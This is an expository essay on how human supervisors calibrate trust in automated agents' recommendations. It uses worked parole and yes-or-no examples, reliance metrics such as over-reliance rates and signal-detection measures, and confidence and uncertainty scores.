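# What a human supervisor needs to know before accepting or rejecting an agent's recommendation

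## Accepting or rejecting an agent's recommendation

Software now makes predictions or recommends actions in many decisions for which a person is still responsible. A judge sees a risk score, a doctor sees a suggested diagnosis, and an engineer sees a language model's proposed change to a running system. The person can accept or override the recommendation, and either choice can be a mistake.

*Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022), a survey of research on accepting or rejecting an agent's recommendation, starts with a parole hearing. An examiner must decide whether to release an inmate. To make such decisions more consistent, the examiner has a program that reviews the inmate's record and other attributes and recommends approval or refusal. In one case, the examiner favours release but the program recommends refusal. Officially the two are partners,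 but only the examiner has a legal and ethical duty to get the decision right. In practice, then, the examiner is a supervisor who must decide whether to overrule a subordinate.

A recommendation alone gives the examiner very little to go on. "Refuse" looks the same on the screen whether the inmate resembles thousands of well-documented earlier cases or somebody mistyped a date of birth. To do better than always or never deferring to the agent, the examiner needs other information alongside the recommendation.

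### Trust, reliance and calibration

Here, a supervisor is the person who is responsible for the outcome and may accept or override the recommendation. An agent is an automated system that makes a prediction or recommends or takes an action, from a fixed formula for a risk score to a language model that operates other software. Supporting information is anything else the agent supplies to help the supervisor judge the recommendation. Cancro and colleagues call this "trust calibration meta-information".

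*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of human-factors research (the study of how people work with machines), distinguishes trust from reliance, which people often confuse. Trust is the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the observable behaviour of following the agent. People's beliefs about an agent influence whether they trust it, and trust influences whether they intend to rely on it, but they act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. A clerk with a heavy caseload may follow a program he distrusts because he doesn't have the hour needed to check its output. So a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

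An agent's trustworthiness is how much it actually deserves to be relied on for the task at hand. The idea that a supervisor's trust should match it goes back to Bonnie Muir, who called this calibrating trust. She wrote in 1987 that the supervisor must "set his trust to a level corresponding to" the agent's trustworthiness and then use the agent accordingly (quoted in Cancro et al.).

Muir's formula doesn't specify how often the supervisor should reset the level of trust. Suppose a program is right nine times in ten, and an examiner trusts it at about that level every day and in every case. The examiner is well calibrated on average but still doesn't know which tenth of the recommendations is wrong. Lee and See add two terms for what is missing: trust has good *resolution* when it distinguishes finely between levels of capability, and high *specificity* when it attaches to a particular function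 or moment rather than to the whole system over the long run. Cancro and colleagues define trust calibration in the sense that matters to the examiner, as the process of deciding, case by case, whether a prediction or recommendation deserves trust.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Researchers call the tendency to side with the machine "automation bias" and the tendency to side against it "algorithm aversion". Lee and See use the older terms "misuse" and "disuse" for much the same failures. Neither error does much harm when the recommendation is for a film.

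As an example of over-reliance, Cancro and colleagues cite the loss of a Royal Air Force Tornado, which a US Patriot missile battery shot down over Kuwait in March 2003. They write that the jet would have survived if the operators had not trusted the system. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, partly supports this. The Patriot system showed the returning aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and "to trust the Patriot system". They fired, and both men in the Tornado died. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's flight path changed.

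The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification, and they had learned to accept such classifications. But the inquiry listed eight contributory factors, most of which had nothing to do with the crew's attitude. The criteria in the Patriot computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the known Iraqi threat required. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. The Tornado's identification system, which should answer a radio challenge automatically and mark the aircraft as friendly, had a fault that the Tornado's crew did not know about. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's conclusion that the Patriot crew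 had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

According to the inquiry, the battery challenged the aircraft before firing and got no reply. But the computer already used a missing reply as one criterion for classifying a track as hostile, so the challenge added no new evidence and could hardly have exposed the error. The weakness of this check deserves more attention than the crew's trust in the system. A more suspicious crew with the same screen and the same minute would have had a reason to hesitate, but little evidence that the classification was wrong.

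Other evidence also suggests that a trusting temperament is not the whole problem. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman sorted people by their general readiness to trust automation, then had them monitor an automated system of constant reliability. The more trusting group detected 53.4% of the system's failures, and the less trusting group detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the system can do, though they say this needs further investigation.

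Under-reliance is harder to document from accidents, because ignoring a good recommendation seldom causes visible damage. Cancro and colleagues cite an estimate of how many fewer defendants would have been jailed before trial if judges had agreed with a model about bail. Experiments provide stronger evidence, since that estimate concerns decisions the judges never made.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named algorithm aversion in a 2015 study in which the task was to forecast how well MBA applicants would do. According to Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes preferred human forecasts, even when these were worse. Later studies found the same reluctance in medicine, financial forecasting and employee selection. Sunstein and Gaffe's *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) defines the phenomenon as a preference for human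 forecasters or decision-makers even though algorithms generally outperform them. It also recognises softer forms, in which people prefer a human in the abstract without clear evidence about which performs better. Only the strict form amounts to under-reliance, since rejecting an algorithm's wrong recommendation is not a mistake.

It is unclear how general the aversion is. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people often gave more weight to advice when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. The preference weakened in two experiments that resemble the examiner's position. In one, people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of someone else's. In the other, they had expertise in forecasting. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a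 result, which is one of the clearest cases of under-reliance in the literature. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) ran a preregistered online experiment in which participants evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information on whether a human or an algorithm had produced them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers in that task. It seems safest to treat aversion as a response to particular situations, above all when a person has just watched the algorithm fail or has a competing judgement of their own to defend.

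### What overall accuracy leaves open

Cancro and colleagues make two objections to basing the decision on the program's accuracy. Developers usually measure accuracy on a test set, a batch of cases kept out of the training data. An examiner who is told that the program is 99% accurate cannot tell whether the inmate in the room is the one case in a hundred that it gets wrong. The examiner also cannot tell whether this inmate resembles the people in the test set.

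A hypothetical example shows how far the first objection holds. Suppose the program is right in 99% of cases, the examiner, working alone, is right in 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 10,000 hearings, the program errs 100 times, and the examiner has the right answer in 80 of those. The program is right 9,900 times, and the examiner is wrong in 1,980 of those. They therefore disagree 2,060 times, and the program is right in 96% of the disagreements. The accuracy figures are useful, but they favor the program in every disagreement. An examiner who knows nothing else should defer all 2,060 times, including the 80 in which the examiner was right, and would never use the power to override. If the program and the examiner were each right 70% of the time, they would be equally likely to be right when they disagreed, and the accuracy figures would give no guidance.

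Suppose the program also has a warning light that comes on in 90% of the cases it gets wrong and 5% of those it gets right, regardless of the examiner's judgment. The light comes on in 171 of the 2,060 disagreements, and the program is wrong in 72 of those. The program is still right in most of the cases where the light is on, so the light doesn't settle any single case. But the examiner can now take a long second look at 171 files instead of 2,060 and find nine-tenths of the correctable errors there. Information that tends to differ between cases where the agent is right and cases where it is wrong is called *discriminating* information. An overall accuracy figure is not discriminating, because it is the same for every case.

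The second objection is in one way worse, because it undermines the 99% figure itself. A test score is evidence about cases drawn from the same source as the test cases. In parole, for example, nobody learns whether an inmate who stayed in prison would have reoffended after release, so developers can score a program only on people whom earlier boards released. The 99% may therefore mean very little for an inmate of a kind that boards have rarely released.

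Information that helps a supervisor tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones is also hard to supply. The agent has to signal that its output is wrong in the very cases where it has not detected an error. If its training data were thin or unlike the cases it now handles, that flaw can make both the recommendation and the warning unreliable. Cancro and colleagues compare this problem to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject often fail to notice how little they know.

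### Performance, process and purpose

What, then, could a supervisor's trust reasonably rest on? Lee and See, following work by Lee and Moray in 1992, distinguish three grounds.

*Performance* is what the automation does now and has done in the past, including how reliable and predictable it is and how well it achieves the operator's goals. The examiner might ask how often the program's predictions came true for inmates like this one.

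*Process* is how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation. The examiner would want to know which parts of the record led to the recommendation, and whether a method that relies on, say, the number of past arrests suits a man whose arrests all date from one bad year.

*Purpose* is why the designers built the automation and whether people are using it as they intended. A program designed to decide which inmates most need supervision after release may rank people sensibly for that purpose and still be the wrong tool for deciding who stays in prison.

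Lee and See drew these headings from older research on trust between people, where similar divisions recur. One influential scheme uses ability, integrity and benevolence. In Zuboff's field study of workers adapting to new technology, trust grew first from trial and error, then from an understanding of how the technology operated, and finally became something like faith.

The grounds for trust also support one another. People can infer something about a system's process by watching it perform, and they can estimate how it will perform if they understand its process. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several grounds, but is easily shaken when it rests on only one. This may partly explain why people lost trust in the algorithm in the MBA study, if they had only its forecasts to judge it by.

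People do trust an agent on these grounds, but the same grounds may not help them catch its errors. A clear account of the program's method may make the examiner more willing to accept everything it recommends, including its wrong refusals. Lee and See warn that making information available will not ensure appropriate trust, and that its presentation has to fit the way people form trust. Only an experiment can show whether a given kind of information helps a supervisor tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

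An agent can support its recommendation with information such as its confidence and uncertainty, its track record, and records of what it planned and did. It can explain the recommendation by pointing to influential inputs or similar cases, and it can give written reasons with evidence that the supervisor can check. It can also state its purpose and the consequences it expects.

Cancro and colleagues confine the question to one supervisor, one agent and one recommendation at a time. They set aside teams of agents, the gradual growth of trust, and information the supervisor gets from elsewhere, such as how risky the task is. The situation they study can still arise often. A language model carrying out a long job may ask the same person for approval dozens of times in an afternoon, and that person must evaluate each request.

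## How supervisors decide, and how their decisions are scored

A supervisor can err by approving a bad request or refusing a good one, and the two errors are seldom equally harmful. Suppose a language model's request is to delete some old files. Wrongly approving it may destroy work that nobody can recover, while wrongly refusing it wastes a little disk space, so the supervisor should approve only when almost certain that the deletion is safe. If the request is to make a backup, wrongly refusing is the worse error, so a weak hunch that the backup is useful is enough to approve it.

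### When to accept

Decision theory turns this into a rule. Let p be the chance that the recommendation is right, given everything the supervisor knows about the case. Let A be the cost of accepting a wrong recommendation and R the cost of rejecting a right one. Accepting costs (1 − p) × A on average, because the recommendation is wrong with probability 1 − p. Rejecting costs p × R on average. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

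p > A / (A + R).

The threshold is 50% if both mistakes are equally bad, and 90% if wrongly accepting is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting.

The rule is a special case of choosing the option with the highest expected payoff given the available information. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the general principle with an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without one and 50 for carrying one on a dry day. If an app recommends leaving the umbrella at home, A is 100 and R is 50, so the user should accept only when the app is more than two-thirds likely to be right. If the app recommends taking the umbrella, the two values swap and the threshold falls to one-third.

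If a parole examiner thinks that releasing someone who reoffends is four times as bad as keeping someone harmless in prison, the examiner should be 80% sure that a recommendation to release is right before following it, but only 20% sure of a recommendation to refuse. The examiner or the law has to supply the number four, because the calculation takes it as given.

The supervisor can often also check the recommendation by reading the file, phoning a clerk or running the code. Suppose a check costs C and always reveals the truth. It is worth making when C is less than the expected cost of the better choice without it, which is the smaller of (1 − p) × A and p × R. That amount is largest when p is at the threshold, and it falls to zero as the supervisor becomes certain either way. A check that misses some errors is worth less, and one like the Patriot battery's radio challenge is worth almost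 nothing.

### One hundred cases

The hypothetical parole program was so much more accurate than the examiner that it was right in nearly all their disagreements. Many supervisors and agents are more evenly matched. Suppose an agent and a supervisor answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The agent gets 80 right and the supervisor, working alone, gets 75. They give the same answer to 65 questions, and are right on 60 of them and wrong on 5. They disagree on the other 35. Since each question has only two possible answers, one of them must be right whenever they disagree. The agent is right on 20 of these questions and the supervisor on 15.

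An agent that is right 80% of the time can be right in only 57% of its disagreements with the supervisor, because most of its correct answers are ones the supervisor would have given anyway. In the same case, the agent is right 92% of the time when the two agree. A supervisor who relies on the 80% figure will trust the agent too much when they disagree and too little when they agree.

Whether this matters depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold for accepting is 50%. The 57% is above that, and accepting every recommendation yields 80 right answers instead of 75. But if accepting a wrong answer is twice as bad, the threshold is 67%, and a supervisor who relies on the headline figure of 80% accepts 35 recommendations that it would be better to reject.

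Now suppose both mistakes are equally bad and the agent has a warning light. Among the disagreements, the light comes on in 12 of the 15 cases where the agent is wrong and in 4 of the 20 where it is right. The agent is therefore right in 25% of the disagreements when the light is on and 84% when it is off. A supervisor who overrides the agent when the light is on, and accepts otherwise, gets 28 of the 35 disagreements right. Adding the 60 correct shared answers gives a total of 88, more than either could get alone.

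If this were replaced with a light that comes on in 60% of the agent's errors and 60% of its correct answers, the agent would be right 57% of the time whether the light was on or off. A supervisor who obeyed the light would override 9 wrong answers and 12 right ones, ending up with 77 right answers instead of the 80 they would get by accepting everything. Human-AI teams often do worse than their better member would alone, and a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues cite, found that they do so on average.

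Both warning lights come on for most of the agent's errors, but one comes on more often than the other when the agent is right. A supervisor who remembers only the errors that a warning caught won't notice this difference. Supporting information has to help distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Otherwise it can change how many recommendations a supervisor accepts, but it can't help the supervisor choose which ones to accept.

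A good warning can help a supervisor more than a more accurate agent would. If the agent were right in 85 cases but had no warning light, the supervisor's best policy would be to accept everything and get 85 right, fewer than the 88 possible with the weaker agent and its warning light. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for agents that state their confidence. In some settings, people do better with a less accurate AI if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply.

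The light also helps a supervisor decide where to spend effort. Suppose a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and a reliable check as a loss of 0.3. Without any warning, the supervisor should check all 35 disagreements, for a total loss of 10.5. With the discriminating light, it is better to follow the light, check nothing and make 7 mistakes. If a check counts as only 0.2, the best plan is to check the 16 cases where the light is on and accept the other 19, for a total loss of 6.2. Checking all 35 would bring a loss of 7, so the light now saves only 0.8, compared with 3.5 when each check was a larger loss.

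### What a piece of information is worth

Guo and colleagues define the value of information as the best expected result someone could achieve with it, minus the best they could achieve without it. In the example, the discriminating light is worth 8 more right answers per hundred. The other light is worth nothing, because anyone who understood it would ignore it. The three answers lost by obeying it result from misuse, so they are not subtracted from the light's value.

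They also define *complementary* information value, which is how much a signal could add to the information already in somebody's decisions. By this measure, the supervisor's answers in the example add nothing to the agent's, even though the supervisor is right in 15 cases where the agent is wrong. With both sets of answers but no warning, the best policy is still to accept every recommendation, which gives the same 80 as the agent alone. The supervisor's knowledge becomes useful only when something indicates which cases to use it in.

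Guo and colleagues tested the idea on 421 people recruited online, who estimated house prices from six features, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The researchers labeled two of the features "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people could not interpret them. One AI used all six features, with noise added to limit its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could understand. Both were off by a little over 14% on average, but only the six-feature AI's predictions included information from the two features that people could not interpret.

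Averaged over all the displays, the six-feature AI reduced people's error only slightly more than the four-feature AI did, by 6.24 percentage points compared with 5.96. The difference was larger when the screen highlighted the features that gave the AI information people lacked, with reductions of 6.94 and 5.31 points. The experimenters built this complementary information into the task, so the result shows that people can use such information, but not how often real agents have it.

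Data suggest that people leave much of the information in AI predictions unused. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions alone carried about 65% of the information value available in the task, and people's unaided judgements carried about 15%. After people had seen the AI's predictions, their judgements still carried only about 30%, so they would have done better by copying the AI. In chest X-rays, by contrast, radiologists' reports added information to each of five AI models, and each model added information to the reports, so copying either one would have lost information.

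These values are upper limits because they assume a supervisor who knows how often each signal occurs with each outcome and uses that information perfectly. No working examiner has those frequencies available.

### What people do instead

Supervisors seldom know p, A or R as numbers. They rely on things they can observe, such as how sure they feel, whether the agent agrees with them, and how much work it would take to check.

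Research on the role of confidence goes back to Lee's 1992 doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, and a 1994 paper of the same title by Lee and Moray. They had operators run a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which they could switch between automatic and manual control. Operators generally used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and took over when the reverse was true.

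Comparing trust in the agent with self-confidence gives the right decision if both are accurate for the case at hand, the questions are yes-or-no, and all errors are equally serious. Under these conditions, whichever party is more accurate overall is also right in more of the disagreements. In the example, the agent gets 80 answers right and the supervisor gets 75. That five-answer difference comes entirely from the disagreements, where the agent is right 20 times and the supervisor 15.

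In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 master's students visual puzzles with a missing panel. The students chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. An on-screen notice told them the AI's past accuracy was about 76%. The student's first answer differed from the AI's in 206 trials. Among these, students adopted the AI's answer in 81.8% of trials where their initial confidence was 1 and 35.9% of trials where it was 5. The association held after the researchers adjusted for whether the student and the AI were right. Each extra point of confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer.

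The accuracies that Cohen and colleagues report imply that the AI was right in 108 of the 206 trials, or 52%. This is far below the advertised 76%, and the gap is similar to the drop from 80% to 57% in the worked example. The students' confidence strongly affected which of the AI's answers they adopted. After seeing those answers, they were right in 103 trials, five fewer than if they had adopted every answer. The researchers planned this exploratory analysis after the experiment, and the sample was small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

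Taking advice can also change the confidence that people are supposed to weigh it against. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip and offered them a language model's plan. People asked for the plan more when they were confident in the AI and less when they were confident in themselves, much as Lee and Moray's operators did. In a second experiment, 300 people were randomly assigned to receive advice or not, and those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. The researchers had removed a key step from each AI plan. People who chose or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information.

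Agreement is another cue. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes earlier research suggesting that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. This is partly justified, because in the worked example agreement raises the chance that the agent is right from 80% to 92%. But that figure assumes that the supervisor and the agent make their mistakes independently. If a misleading entry in a file tends to lead both to the same mistake, so that they are wrong together in 12 cases out of 100 instead of 5, agreement raises the chance only to 85%. Supervisors have the least reason to look for these shared errors, because the agent's conclusion matches their own.

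*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as the result of a choice between strategies, whereas many researchers had explained it as a bias or a result of misplaced trust. A person can accept the AI's answer, work out the answer alone, or check what the AI has supplied. People tend to choose, not necessarily consciously, whichever strategy seems most worthwhile given the effort and time it takes and the accuracy or reward it brings. On this account, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than it would be without one.

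Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

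When people saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more errors in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the path made no notable difference at either size, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. The researchers had expected a reduction in the medium mazes too. Other studies in the series varied how hard the explanation was to check, for instance by giving the path as a written list of directions. Over-reliance fell more when checking was easier. It also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

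The results fit the account well, but the setting favours it, because few explanations outside a laboratory reveal an error as plainly as a line drawn through a wall. Participants' strategic choice also differs from the ideal rule in a way that matters for real supervisors. Under the rule, the decision should take A, R and C all into account. In practice, the supervisor bears the effort of checking, while most of the harm from wrongly refusing parole falls on the inmate. A tired examiner can therefore check far too little while responding rationally to the incentives.

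### Scoring the decisions

To score a supervisor, a researcher has to know the right answer in each case. It also helps to know what the supervisor would have answered without advice. Most experimenters find this out by asking for an answer before showing the advice, though asking may affect the decision.

Vasconcelos and colleagues define the *over-reliance rate* as the share of the agent's wrong recommendations that people accept. The *under-reliance rate* is the share of its right recommendations that they reject. The supervisor who follows the discriminating light in disagreements and accepts shared answers has an over-reliance rate of 40%. The agent is wrong in 20 cases, and the supervisor accepts 8 of these errors, 5 after making the same mistake and 3 because the light stayed off. The supervisor also rejects 4 of the agent's 80 right answers, an under-reliance rate of 5%.

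These rates reflect both reliance and coincidence. A supervisor who never looks at the agent's answers still gives the same wrong answer in 5 of the 20 cases the agent gets wrong, and so scores 25% for over-reliance.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that avoid this problem. Among cases where the supervisor's first answer was wrong and the agent was right, *relative AI reliance* is the share in which the supervisor switches to the right answer. Among cases where the supervisor's first answer was right and the agent was wrong, *relative self-reliance* is the share in which the supervisor keeps the right answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) adopts both measures and leaves out cases without an initial disagreement, because those do not clearly show whether anyone relied on the system. The supervisor with the discriminating light scores 16 out of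 20 on relative AI reliance and 12 out of 15 on relative self-reliance, or 80% on each.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance should be interpreted together. Someone who accepts every recommendation scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance. Someone who switches in 40% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, scores 40% on AI reliance and 60% on self-reliance. In yes-or-no tasks, the two scores add up to 100% for anyone who cannot tell right advice from wrong, and a higher total suggests some ability to do so.

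Some findings about explanations are less encouraging than they first appear. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that listed influential features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. People seem to have become more willing to switch to the AI's advice but no better at judging when they should. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on whether people followed the advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice.

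Signal detection theory separates the two things that such results confuse. It models an observer who has some amount of evidence and reports a signal when the evidence passes a threshold. Here the signal is a right recommendation. A hit is accepting a right recommendation, and a false alarm is accepting a wrong one. *Sensitivity*, written d', is the distance between the evidence people have in right cases and in wrong cases, in units of its spread. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

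d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. In the 35 disagreements, the supervisor with the discriminating light accepts 16 of 20 right answers and 3 of 15 wrong ones, so H is 0.8 and F is 0.2. These give a d' of 1.68 and a criterion c of 0. With the uninformative light, H and F are both 0.4, so d' is 0 and c is 0.25, which indicates a mild tendency to reject.

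For a supervisor who accepts everything, H and F are both 1 and z is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction in a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates. Here the correction gives a d' of 0.12 and a c of −1.92, although the supervisor's true sensitivity is zero. The 0.12 arises only because there are 20 right answers and 15 wrong ones.

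| What the supervisor does | Right answers | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the discriminating light | 88 | 40% | 5% | 80% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Follows the uninformative light | 77 | 55% | 15% | 40% | 60% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.12 (corrected) | −1.92 (corrected) |
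| Ignores the agent | 75 | 25% | 25% | 0% | 100% | −0.12 (corrected) | 1.92 (corrected) |

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) connects these rates to the accuracy of the pair. If a person is right with probability h and an AI with probability a, and their errors are independent, the person's final answers are right with probability

h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − F) + (1 − h) × a × H.

The three terms cover the cases where the person and the agent are both right, where the person correctly keeps their own answer, and where the person correctly switches to the agent's. Substituting 0.75 and 0.80, with the rates for the discriminating light, gives 0.60 + 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.88, which matches the 88% found by counting.

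The formula also shows why accuracy is a poor measure of whether supporting information works. A supervisor who follows the uninformative light can go from 77 right answers to 80 by accepting everything, which changes only the criterion and not sensitivity. For the same reason, adding a reassuring but empty explanation may well raise accuracy if the agent is better than its users, and would lower it if the agent were worse.

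*Beyond AI advice* compares taking advice with having a second person settle each disagreement. If that person is also right 75% of the time and makes independent errors, the expected total in the example is about 86. The second opinion helps identify the agent's errors because it goes against the agent on 75% of them and on only 25% of its correct answers.

A supervisor who stands to lose much more by wrongly accepting than by wrongly rejecting should lean towards rejection, so a criterion away from zero is not in itself a fault. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), an earlier paper by the Northwestern University group behind the umbrella example, deals with these losses directly. It separates the payoff people lose by following the AI too often or too seldom from the payoff they lose by following it in the wrong cases. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel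 reviews, highlighting influential words and stating the model's accuracy led to similar losses of the first kind, but people lost less by following the AI in the wrong cases when they saw the accuracy figure. The original researchers had judged trust by how often people accepted the AI's recommendations, a measure that cannot reveal this difference.

All these measures depend on cases where the agent was wrong, so the more accurate the agent, the harder it is to find out whether its supervisor would catch a mistake. In the example, the relative self-reliance of 80% is based on 15 cases, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 55% to 93%. An agent that is right 99% of the time would make only 10 errors in 1,000 cases.

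### What researchers measure

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, out of 729 search results, that used at least one behavioural measure of appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen reported over-reliance, and only eight reported under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Eight counted how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched to its answer, but neither count shows whether the AI was right.

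Researchers also define over-reliance differently. In the review's appendix, it is the share of initial disagreements in which the advice led people to change a right answer to a wrong one. For the supervisor with the discriminating light, that is 3 out of 35, or 9%. Vasconcelos and colleagues' definition gives 40% for the same behaviour. Anyone comparing over-reliance rates between papers needs to check the denominators first.

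The experiments share other limits. Twenty of the 22 relied on lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. In most, participants accepted or rejected the advice as a whole, and there was one right answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that text from generative AI often has no single right answer. An engineer who reviews a language model's proposed change to a program may keep half of it, and none of the rates in the table accounts for partial acceptance. Raees and Papangelis also note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance changes as people gain experience with a system.

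Twenty of the 22 experiments also asked people for their impressions, including their trust, confidence and sense of understanding. What people report is only loosely related to what they do, so questionnaires are a poor substitute for behavioural measures, even though they are cheap and do not require the researcher to know the right answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much people said they relied on the AI and how often they followed its advice was 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People tended to report lower reliance if they used the underlying evidence in their decisions, and higher reliance if they used the AI's explanations. A designer who tried to maximise reported reliance might therefore see discouraging people from looking at the evidence as an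 improvement.

Even a questionnaire that perfectly predicted how often people accept advice would not measure whether they accept the right advice, which matters most. Suppose two supervisors each accept the system's recommendation in 19 of the 35 disagreements. One follows the discriminating light and gets 28 right, while the other tosses a coin and gets about 18 right. Both might give the system the same trust rating. Confidence ratings have a similar weakness. When Cohen and colleagues' students saw an explanation of the AI's answer after seeing the answer itself, their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

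## Confidence and uncertainty

The warning light in the worked example had known error rates. Few real agents have comparable figures, and the nearest substitute is usually a confidence score. A parole program, for example, might attach "80%" to its recommendation to refuse parole. The meaning of that number depends on how the developers computed it, and an examiner who takes it to mean something else may be badly misled.

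### Likelihood, doubt and unfamiliar input

The simplest reading of "80%" is that this particular answer has an 80% chance of being right. Many programs produce such a figure as a by-product. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, adds up weighted inputs to get a score s, then converts it into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−s). Similarly, a neural network that chooses among several answers takes the exponential of each answer's score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Its confidence is the largest of these probabilities. With a language model, researchers can look at the probability it gave to each fragment of text, ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back, or ask it how sure it is.

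A probability alone does not show where the doubt comes from. Cancro and colleagues distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in whatever the agent is predicting, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from limited data or knowledge. A common way to separate the two is to train several models on different random samples of the same data and see whether they agree. The calculation uses entropy, a measure of doubt in bits:

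H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For a prediction with two possible outcomes, entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and zero at certainty. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of their individual predictions, and the epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part.

Suppose four models estimate the chance that an inmate will reoffend. For one inmate, all four estimate 50%. The total uncertainty is 1 bit and the models' average entropy is also 1 bit, so none of the uncertainty is epistemic. For another inmate, two models estimate 5% and two estimate 95%. The average prediction is again 50% and the total uncertainty is again 1 bit, but each model's entropy is only 0.29 bits, so the other 0.71 bits are epistemic. If the screen showed only "50%", a supervisor could not tell the two cases apart.

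The examiner should treat disagreement between the models differently from agreement on 50%. If the models disagree, their training data probably included too few similar inmates, and an examiner who has dealt with such people may well have relevant knowledge that the program lacks. If they agree on 50%, studying the same file for longer is unlikely to help, but new facts might, because an outcome that looks like chance given some inputs may be more predictable given others. For example, a program that is given only the criminal record cannot take into account that the inmate has a job waiting for him.

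The program may also face a case unlike anything in its training data, which researchers call *out-of-distribution* input. One way to detect this is to measure how far the new case is from the closest training case. The developers turn each training case into a list of numbers and put the numbers on a common scale, for instance by dividing each by its standard deviation across the training cases. They then take some ordinary cases kept out of training, measure the distance from each to its closest training case, and find the distance that only 5% of them exceed. The program flags any new case whose distance is greater than that.

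Suppose the mistyped date of birth from the first section turns a man of 35 into a man of 85, the oldest comparable inmate in the training data is 70, and the standard deviation of age is 10 years. If everything else matches, his nearest neighbour is 1.5 units away. If only 5% of ordinary cases are more than 0.4 units from their nearest neighbour, the program flags the file. It would miss a typing error that turned 35 into 53, since plenty of inmates are 53. It would also flag one ordinary case in twenty, because the cutoff is set at 5%.

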